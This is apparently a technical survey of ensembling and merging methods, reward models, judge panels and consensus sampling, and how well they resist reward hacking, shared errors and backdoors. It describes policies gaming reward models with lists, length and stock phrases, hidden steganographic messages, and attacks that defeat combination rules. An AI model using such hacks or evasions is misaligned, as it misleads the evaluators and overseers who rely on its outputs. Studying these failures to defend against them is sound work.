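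The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs from the preference data. Those of the largest size averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models also scored each other's top choices higher when they came from the same pretraining run. So reward models fine-tuned from the same base shared errors that ordinary accuracy tests hadn't revealed.

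Eisenstein and colleagues then built output ensembles of five reward models. For the largest models, Reddit summaries chosen by reranking with a single reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five runs raised it to 90%. Ensembles from different pretraining runs also did best in reinforcement learning on the Reddit and assistant tasks. With these ensembles, the judge's score rarely fell while the training objective was still rising, but with single reward models it often did.

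The judge in these comparisons was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, so it could share the smaller models' errors. As a check, the researchers asked PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen that data, to compare answers directly. Ensembles still beat single reward models, but PaLM 2's judgements revealed more reward hacking in reinforcement learning than the T5 judge had.

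Different pretraining probably helped because preference data covers a limited range of answers. Outside that range, the score depends on how the underlying language model represents text, and changing the fine-tuning seed hardly affects that. Separate pretraining lowers ρ in the formula for correlated errors. However, networks pretrained from different random starts generally can't be combined by weight averaging.

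### Hacks that survived the ensemble

Even the ensembles with different pretraining left some forms of reward hacking in place. Eisenstein and colleagues documented five, using the 770-million-weight reward models:

- On the assistant task, about 8% of answers in the preference data were formatted as lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers were.
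- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest sequence of characters that a Reddit summary shared with the original post also doubled.
- On the third task, summaries became shorter.
- Those summaries also left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has less in it to get wrong.

The ensemble's members didn't all have to favour lists for the habit to appear. When the researchers trained a policy against each of the five members separately, three of the policies reached about 50% lists, and that was enough for the policy trained against the whole ensemble to reach about 50% too.

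Such an error can arise from summary length. In the preference data, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, so every reward model learned to score longer summaries higher. The data had no examples from which the models could learn when a summary was too long. All five extrapolated in the same direction, so they agreed even when the policy wrote summaries far longer than any in the data.

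More cautious ways of combining the scores made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the score when members disagree. The plain mean usually did about as well as any of these. (The minimum and median also need extra care. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt doesn't change which answers it prefers, so training leaves that constant arbitrary. It has no effect on how the mean ranks answers to a prompt, but it can determine which model supplies the minimum. The researchers therefore added a term to the training loss that keeps scores near zero.)

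### Averaging the weights of reward models

To avoid running several reward models on every answer the policy writes, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average the weights instead:

1. Start from a language model that has already learned to follow instructions, and add a layer that outputs a score.
2. Fine-tune several copies on the same preference data, with different data orders and slightly different settings. The copies may also start from different checkpoints of the instruction training.
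3. Take the plain mean of their weights and use the result as the reward model.

They expected weight averaging to discard memorised mistakes better than an output ensemble does. Preference labels are noisy, and a network can often fit a wrong label only by memorising a peculiarity of that example. Separate runs tend to memorise different peculiarities. If each run learns a feature with probability p, an output ensemble of many runs gives that feature a weight of p, while a weight average gives it p². The weight is squared because layers multiply, as described earlier, and here the effect applies to features that vary from run to run.

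Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and compared a weight average of two reward models with an output ensemble of the same two. The weight average matched fewer of the wrong labels and ranked summaries from other models slightly more accurately.

The effect was in the direction the theory predicts, but it was small. Every combination agreed with roughly 45% to 49% of the wrong labels. These models were about 77% accurate on new pairs, so a model that had memorised nothing should agree with only about 23% of the wrong labels. Averaging two models therefore left most of the memorised errors in place. Averaging more models should remove more of these errors, as it did with Zaman and colleagues' memorised news articles.

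The effect on reinforcement learning was larger. When a policy was trained with a single reward model, its score from a larger, independent reward model rose and then collapsed. Averaging the weights of two or six reward models raised the peak and delayed the collapse. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak. An output ensemble of two, the only size tested because of the resources required, did worse than a weight average of two. A policy trained with the six-model average beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons.

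Some of the 79.4% may come from reward hacking. The language model that judged these comparisons had also labelled the preference data. If it favoured long summaries, the reward models would learn to favour them, the policy would write them, and the judge would count this as an improvement. Ramé and colleagues concede that if every reward model relies mostly on length, the average probably will too. They also acknowledge that an output ensemble can combine models with different architectures and pretraining, the source of the most useful variety Eisenstein and colleagues found.

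### Merging experts inside one reward model

A more recent method, *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), creates the variety within a single network. Fu and Xue start with an ordinary fine-tuned language model and turn it into a mixture-of-experts model by copying some of its layers into eight versions each, called experts. In each of these layers, one expert is always active, and a router chooses which of the other seven process each piece of text. After training the model on preference data, they merge each layer's eight experts into one by a weighted average.

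The always-active expert gets a weight of 0.75, and the seven others share the remaining 0.25 in proportions learned from 1,000 preference pairs. If those proportions were equal, a weight change present in only one of the seven would shrink to one twenty-eighth of its size. A weight change in the always-active expert keeps at least three quarters of its size.

The table compares reward models built from TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. The merged model is the version trained with six routed experts active at a time.

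| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs (%) | Training time (hours) | Time to score a batch (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 44.6 | 1 | 382 |
| Output ensemble of four | 55.0 | 4 | 1,544 |
| Merged experts | 57.6 | 2 | 382 |

Policies trained with the merged model won 36.4% of comparisons against policies trained with the single reward model, lost 21.3% and tied the rest. Against policies trained with the ensemble, they won 22.0% and lost 17.6%. A version trained with four active experts lost to the ensemble more often than it won. According to a larger judge, both versions generally produced better policies than a weight average of three reward models made as in *WARM*.

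The speed is a clear advantage, but the evidence on reward hacking is weaker. The single reward model scored below the 50% expected from guessing on the helpfulness pairs, so it was easy to improve on. The larger judge was trained on the same preference data, so it couldn't reliably detect errors that came from that data. Even by its scores, policies trained with the merged model got worse after their peak, though much less than those trained with the single model.

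### Averaging the trained policies

Another option is to average the policies and leave the reward model unchanged. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) does this in three steps. During training, each policy's KL penalty measures its distance from a running average of its own weights, so the penalty loosens gradually. WARP then merges several separately trained policies using spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), and finally moves the merged weights part of the way back towards the starting model. The result can be the starting point for another round. With Gemma 7B, this gave higher rewards for the same KL divergence, and the final models outperformed other open models of the time.

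A higher reward indicates better behaviour only if the reward model is accurate. All the policies in *WARP* train against the same reward model, so they are likely to learn the same reward hacks, and merging them would keep those hacks. The last step shrinks everything that training added, so it should weaken the hacks, but it also lowers the reward somewhat.

*Rewarded soups* (2023) instead averages policies trained on different rewards, with mixing weights chosen after training. It reports that this is an efficient way to get close to the best available trade-offs between the rewards, and that it can reduce the harm from a reward that doesn't match what people want. Policies trained on different rewards are less likely to share a hack, unless the rewards have an error in common.

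### What a larger ensemble converges to

By 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues had proved a theorem about output ensembles. They compare two policies. One is trained on the mean score of n reward models from independent runs of one training procedure, and the other is trained on the average of all the reward models that the procedure could produce. The expected difference in true reward between the two policies shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many reward models.

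A larger ensemble leads towards the policy that is best according to r̄. This is the right policy if the training procedure is unbiased, because r̄ is then the true reward, but if the procedure has a bias, r̄ has it too.

This also helps explain the result on pretraining seeds. If all the reward models come from one pretraining run, r̄ includes that run's quirks. If each has its own pretraining run, r̄ averages over the different runs' quirks as well, and the remaining bias comes from what the runs still share, such as the preference data and the architecture.

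The theorem gives a rate but doesn't show how many models are needed in practice. The proof multiplies the typical error of the averaged reward by a constant that can be as large as exp(2m/λ)/λ, where m is the largest size a reward can have. For rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the constant can reach nearly five billion. This is a worst case, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments to test the typical case.

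### Why agreement among judges proves little

If reward models disagree about an answer, at least one of them must be wrong, so it seems natural to trust the answers on which they agree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why this fails. In the simplest version of their analysis, each of J judges gives a score made of three parts:

score = true quality + shared error c + the judge's own error u

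If these errors are independent of one another, then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. The shared error c doesn't appear in it at all. Take two panels of five judges, where every judge has an error variance of 1:

| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Variance of the mean score's error |
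|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Only separate errors | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The second panel disagrees ten times as much and is far more accurate.

No calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and every judge may have scored it 3 points too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires information from outside the panel.

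Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the mean score overstates the quality of the best-scoring of K answers. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the overstatement is on average at most √(2v·ln K), apart from any constant offset, where v is the variance of the mean score's error. For K = 16, the bound is 2.3 for the first panel and 1.1 for the second. It grows slowly with K, but it assumes that the errors keep the same statistical behaviour throughout the search, which reinforcement learning can easily violate as the policy changes.

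When researchers use a stronger judge as the outside reference and subtract its score from every panel member's score, the judge's random errors enter all the differences and look like an error that the panel shares. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with independent errors avoid this, but the errors of two language models may well not be independent.

In an audit of real judges, combining scores helped modestly. Five reward models ranked 32 answers from a very small language model to each of 120 test problems from the school mathematics dataset GSM8K. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems, but choosing by the judges' mean score found a correct answer for only 10%. That was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Five other ways of choosing an answer, including using the minimum score and trusting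 the best single judge, found a correct one for between 7.5% and 10.8% of the problems, and none was clearly better than the mean. In a separate audit, a panel of four judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges.

### Panels of language models as the reward

Developers increasingly use an ordinary language model to judge answers instead of a trained reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked a language model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K this way, with the model judging its own answers. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward was based on the true answers.

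With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had turned into stock phrases that the judge scored highly, such as declaring that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeating the final answer over and over.

They then tried a panel of four judges: the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average of the four log-probabilities, which should make the panel fairly strict. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average corresponds to a probability of only 31%. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training as the reward rose. The policy had found patterns of false reasoning that most judges accepted, despite the judges' different developers and pretraining.

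Giving the judge a little outside information worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer into the judge's prompt for 10% of the training questions, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. Afrin and Shihab argue that a panel can't supply this kind of information on its own.

The usual measurements can also fail to show the damage from a shared error. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer the judge accepted earned 1 point, a rejected one earned 0, and "I don't know" earned half a point. The models never learned to abstain under a lenient judge, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter.

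One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers that Llama gave in training about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. On new questions after training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former states' capitals it had known, but still named capitals of present-day countries. It hadn't forgotten the capitals it refused to name, since it got 94% of them right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". Its accuracy and overall rate of abstaining were about the same as after training with equally strict random rejections, so the problem could not have been detected from either number.

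A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent this. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and training on the vote removed 85% of the category in one case and 95% in another. The judges often shared the error. In a comparison of four judges from different developers, when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

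By contrast, when a judge rewarded a wrong answer to an individual question, the model memorised that answer, but only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Errors about a whole kind of question carried over almost completely and became more extreme. Llama, for example, refused most of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted. Averaging judges is therefore best at removing mistakes about individual answers, which matter least here.

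Yue and Vance got better results without an outside judge. They sampled answers from each model before training, then rewarded the model for giving the majority answer and for abstaining when the samples disagreed. The trained models earned about as much true reward on new questions as models trained with the correct answers, and refused only about one in ten of the questions about former capitals whose answers they knew.

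## Combining outputs instead of weights

The clinic could also keep its five downloaded models separate and combine their answers. The rule for combining them would determine whether patients ever saw the bad advice.

### Five rules for three models

Suppose three models answer a question that has one harmful and one harmless answer. The carrier gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.9, and the two clean models give it 0.001 each. A system could combine them in any of these ways:

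- Mean: average the three probabilities of each answer. This is the same as picking a model at random and using its answer, so it is also called a mixture.
- Median: take the middle probability of each answer.
- Majority vote: let each model pick an answer, and use the one that most of them picked.
- Minimum: take the lowest probability of each answer.
- Product: multiply the three probabilities of each answer and take the cube root.

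The mean for the harmful answer is about 0.30, so a plain mixture gives that answer about a third as often as the carrier does. The median is 0.001. With the median, minimum or product, the combined values don't always add up to 1 across the possible answers, so the system divides each value by their total. The table shows the probability of the harmful answer after this division.

| Rule | One carrier (%) | Two carriers (%) | Three carriers (%) |
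|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Median | 0.1 | 90 | 90 |
| Majority vote | 0.2 | 81 | 97 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Product | 2 | 30 | 90 |

The median and the vote work well when one of the three models carries the unwanted behaviour, but fail when two do. The minimum still works with two, because one clean model is enough to keep the probability of the harmful answer low. If all three models carry the behaviour, no rule helps, and a vote makes the harmful answer more likely than any single model does.

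An attacker can defeat the minimum, even though it looks safest here. Suppose the carrier gives the harmful answer a probability of 1 and the harmless one 0. The minimum is then 0.001 for the harmful answer and 0 for the harmless one, and dividing by their total raises the harmful answer to 100%. The product fails in the same way. Under either rule, a model that gives every answer but its own a probability of 0 can make the system choose its answer, unless the system is allowed to give no answer.

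That division can also cause problems with the median. Real answers can be worded in thousands of ways, and different models give high probability to different wordings. If the medians of all the harmless wordings add up to only 0.01, the division raises the probability of a harmful answer with a median of 0.001 to 9%.

These rules also make the ensemble somewhat less useful. If only one of the three models gets a hard question right, its probabilities may stand out just as the carrier's do, and the median will discard the right answer. With the minimum or product, one weak model can rule out a good answer by giving it a low probability. A vote needs matching answers, which are easy to get for multiple-choice questions but nearly impossible for whole paragraphs. The mean preserves both the knowledge and the faults of each model.

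### Splitting the data to prevent copying

In work on copyright, the minimum and product rules became a method for controlling models' outputs. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to stop a model from reproducing works in its training data. They split the data in two so that each protected work was in only one half, trained a model on each half, and combined the two models' probabilities.

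Suppose each of two models outputs its own memorised text half the time, and otherwise both output the same ordinary text. Each memorised text has a probability of 0 under the other model, so the minimum of its two probabilities is 0 and the combined model never outputs it.

The guarantee, called near access-freeness, compares the combined model with one that never saw the protected work. For any set of outputs E,

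P(combined model gives E) ≤ 2^k · P(model without access gives E)

With the minimum rule, 2^k is at most 1 divided by the overlap of the two models. The overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never give the same output. If the overlap is 0.5, the combined model is at most twice as likely to reproduce the work as a model that never saw it.

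A more practical version draws outputs from a model trained on all the data, and rejects any output that is more than 2^k times as likely under that model as under either half-trained one. Vyas and colleagues tested it on an image generator. They added many copies of two pictures to the training set, until these made up about 2% of it, and the ordinary model reproduced both. With k = 500, the method rejected 3.5% of images, and none of the 2,000 it let through was a copy. (A factor of 2^500 sounds useless, but they estimate that a model without access would produce a given picture exactly with a probability of around 2^−7680.)

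They also combined pairs of small language models one token at a time. The combined models predicted text slightly better than either parent. In the larger pair, the loss fell from 3.20 to 3.16 with the minimum and to 3.13 with the product. These language tests measured quality and the size of the bound, but not copying.

The method works because splitting the data keeps the models from memorising the same texts. But a work that appears in many documents can end up in both halves, so protecting a work with m copies may take m + 1 separate models. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the method's guarantee and still let users obtain exact copies, and points out that the guarantee doesn't limit what someone can extract with many prompts.

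### Consensus sampling

People who download models can't control how others split the training data, and usually don't know which models are safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, adapted the copyright method to this situation. Their procedure takes k models, the number s of them that it should treat as safe, and a limit of R rounds:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer y.
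2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the mean of all k.
4. If y fails, start again from step 1. After R failed rounds, give no answer.

In the one-carrier example with s = 2, a round draws the harmful answer 30% of the time but accepts only 0.33% of those draws. Each round therefore outputs the harmful answer 0.1% of the time and the harmless answer 55% of the time. Over four rounds, the procedure gives the harmful answer 0.17% of the time and no answer 4% of the time.

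Kalai and colleagues prove that for any set U of harmful answers,

P(output is in U) ≤ R · (average probability of U among the s safest models)

They call a procedure with this property R-robust. A smaller R means a stricter limit on harm, and a procedure that never answers is 0-robust. Nobody has to define harm in advance or know which models are safe.

The proof is short. In each round, the chance of drawing y is the mean of the k models' probabilities for y. This cancels the denominator in step 3, so the chance of outputting y in that round is the mean of the s smallest of those probabilities. That mean can't exceed the mean over any s models, including the s safest. Over R rounds, the chance of outputting y is therefore at most R times the mean over the s safest models.

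The guarantee is only as good as the s safest models. With two carriers among three models and s = 2, one of the two safest models is a carrier, so the bound is useless. Setting s = 1 restores a strict limit, but the procedure then fails to give an answer within four rounds 65% of the time.

This makes consensus sampling better suited to backdoors than to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models to escape the guarantee, whereas some jailbreaks work on many models that no one has tampered with. Broad misalignment in several fine-tunes of one base model would also escape the guarantee if fewer than s of them were free of it.

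### Why safe models have to overlap

The chance of no answer after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that one round produces an answer. If the safe models never give the same answers, Z can be close to zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on Z when a majority of the models are safe and overlap. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the procedure fails to answer at most 0.9^R of the time, whatever the third model does. Bringing this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the limit on harm to 44 times the safe models' average.

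They also prove that, for given models and a given s, no other rule can produce an answer as often with a stricter worst-case limit on harm.

Overlap can shrink quickly in long answers. Suppose two models face the same small choice of style, and one picks the first option 60% of the time while the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap on that choice is 0.8. Over a hundred independent choices it is about 0.04, even though neither model has produced anything harmful. Overlap shrinks somewhat more slowly in real models, because a model tends to continue in the style an answer began with, even if it would have started differently. But Kalai and colleagues still regard low overlap between ordinary language models as a crucial limitation.

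They expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and short factual answers. For longer answers, they suggest having large models pass brief hints to a small trusted model, which then writes the answer. None of these suggestions has been tested experimentally yet.

### Tests with hidden messages

The experiments concern steganography, in which a model hides a secret message in an answer that looks normal. Readers cannot detect some forms of steganography, but the model that hid the message gives its answer a much higher probability than other models do. Consensus sampling limits what unsafe models can hide in one answer to log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.3 bits for R = 4, though repeated answers can leak more.

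The first experiment used strings of 64 bits instead of text. One safe source generated 0 and 1 with equal probability, another produced 1 slightly more often, and an unsafe source fixed the bits at some positions to encode a secret. Consensus sampling suppressed long secrets far more than short ones. It had little effect on a one-bit secret, because the safe sources produce the right bit by chance about half the time.

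In the second, the image model Janus-Pro-7B drew pictures for 30 prompts. Two sources drew normally and a third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each picture. A mixture would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no pictures with hidden numbers. It returned no picture at all 37% of the time with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four.

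This was about the easiest test possible, and Kalai and colleagues describe it as a sanity check. Both normal sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third gave its own picture a probability of 1. In that case the theory predicts getting no picture 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% of the time, which fits the results given that there were only 30 prompts. Seeing no hidden numbers in so few prompts is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 12%.

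### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected answers. If every round fails, it takes the few answers that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the n − s highest of the probabilities given by the n models, then returns the answer with the highest sum.

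The paper assumes that fewer than half the models are unsafe, and proves that

risk ≤ R · (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · (risk of the fallback step)

The paper treats the second term as negligible because Z is above zero and R can grow. But when the models barely overlap, (1 − Z)^R stays close to 1 for any practical number of rounds, and it gives no useful limit on the risk of the fallback.

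That risk can be large. Suppose three models never word a harmless answer the same way, while the carrier gives one short planted answer a probability of 0.9 and the two clean models each give it 0.001. Harmless answers have no chance of acceptance, so the planted answer always comes closest to acceptance. It also has the highest single probability, so the fallback returns it whenever any round has drawn it, which happens 83% of the time over five rounds. Ordinary consensus sampling would return the planted answer at most 0.5% of the time and otherwise give no answer.

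The paper tested both methods in simulations. It built the safe models' probabilities from three Qwen models' outputs on harmful prompts, then altered those probabilities to imitate unsafe models. The table shows which models the final answers came from. Its last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Unsafe models | Method | Safe model's answer (%) | No answer (%) | Unsafe model's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
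| Fewer than half | Consensus sampling | 20.4 | 71.8 | 7.8 |
| Fewer than half | Reliable version | 82.9 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Half | Consensus sampling | 15.8 | 72.5 | 11.7 |
| Half | Reliable version | 81.5 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Working together | Consensus sampling | 1.5 | 83.0 | 15.6 |
| Working together | Reliable version | 67.9 | 0 | 32.1 |

The paper presents this as a fivefold gain in safety, because it counts only answers from safe models as successes. The new version is far more useful, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models, but it also returns an unsafe model's answer about twice as often. Someone worried about a rare catastrophic answer would do better with the original method, which gives no answer when the models don't agree.

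### How often different models make the same error

Voting and consensus sampling both work only if most of the models are right when one is wrong. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how far this holds for language models.

Models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

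Voting can be worse than using one good model when the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote can't pick out the correct answer when most models agree on a wrong one.

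Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent votes a panel is worth. If n models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. (The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors are really disagreements about language.) On forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. By the same formula, the three are worth about 1.2 forecasters.

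Correlations between pairs of models' errors don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors of every pair have zero correlation. Exactly two models could be wrong on three quarters of the questions and none on the rest, in which case all three never fail together. Or exactly one could be wrong on three quarters of the questions and all three on the remaining quarter.

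A vote can't be right when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. That was only 17 problems, so the exact rate is uncertain.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 open models whether claims were true, and measured how often two models both accepted a false one. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, that happens at a rate of

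p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models that each accept 20% of false claims, this would reduce shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% with ρ still at 0.36 would reduce them to 6.8%. In the actual data, cross-family pairs shared slightly fewer errors than same-family pairs under one way of reading the verdicts (8.9% compared with 9.8%) and slightly more under another (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

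Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

All these studies measured ordinary mistakes, which models can pick up from similar training data. A backdoor planted in one model won't be in the others, even if they often make the same mistakes in law or mathematics. The results therefore suggest that voting may not remove misconceptions, biases and other faults that models tend to share, but they don't show that voting fails against backdoors. Consensus sampling answers more often when the models are similar, because their outputs overlap more, but similar models are also more likely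 to share a harmful answer.

### Outputs or weights

Weight averaging takes the least compute because only one model has to run. Consensus sampling takes more compute than other output ensembles because every model has to score each answer that any of them generates, for up to R rounds.

Combining outputs doesn't require the models to share a base model. A vote needs only the models' answers, but consensus sampling also needs the probability each model assigns to the other models' answers. A company that sells access to its model may not provide those probabilities.

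Averaging weights and combining outputs also differ in how they handle a rare or triggered trait. When Pawlak and colleagues averaged one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones, an ordinary backdoor almost vanished, but one built to survive merging still worked on up to 84% of triggered images. If one of the ten models were picked at random for each image, either backdoor would work on up to 10% of triggered images. That is a higher rate than weight averaging gives for the ordinary backdoor, but a much lower one for the resistant backdoor. A majority vote should stop both, as long as the nine clean models classify the triggered images correctly.

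One contributor can control any linear average of weights because an attacker can make a weight change as large as they like. Averaging raw scores has the same weakness. Suppose nine clean models give the right class a score of 5 and the attacker's class 0, while one backdoored model gives them 0 and 100. The mean scores are 4.5 and 10, so the attacker's class wins. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so one model in ten can add at most 0.1 to the mean probability of an answer. In this example, averaging probabilities gives the attacker's class about 11%. Averaging probabilities, or taking a median or a vote, is therefore a better way to combine classifiers when the aim is to remove a backdoor.

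Consensus sampling's guarantee covers any harmful answer, however rare its trigger, as long as enough models are safe on the prompt. Weight averaging has no comparable guarantee, because the theory about it concerns average loss or approximate behaviour.

Few studies directly compare weight averaging with output ensembling on the same unwanted trait. Weight averaging did slightly better than an output ensemble in Ramé and colleagues' test with wrong preference labels, and both methods failed on ColoredMNIST.

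Chen and colleagues also compared their merging defence against backdoors with two defences that act while the model is writing, CleanGen and one based on speculative decoding. One backdoor in a chat model worked 65% of the time with no defence, 52% with CleanGen, 57% with the speculative decoding defence, and 9.5% with the merging method. But the merging method also adds text to the prompt, and neither of the other two defences uses a median, a vote or consensus sampling, so the comparison provides little evidence about those rules.

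No published test seems to compare a median or consensus rule with weight averaging on the same backdoored or misaligned models. Arora and colleagues' six movie-review classifiers would suit such a test, since there are only two possible answers and five of the six models lack any given backdoor. Averaging their weights left attack success about five percentage points above a clean model's rate, and the median should come closer to the clean rate.
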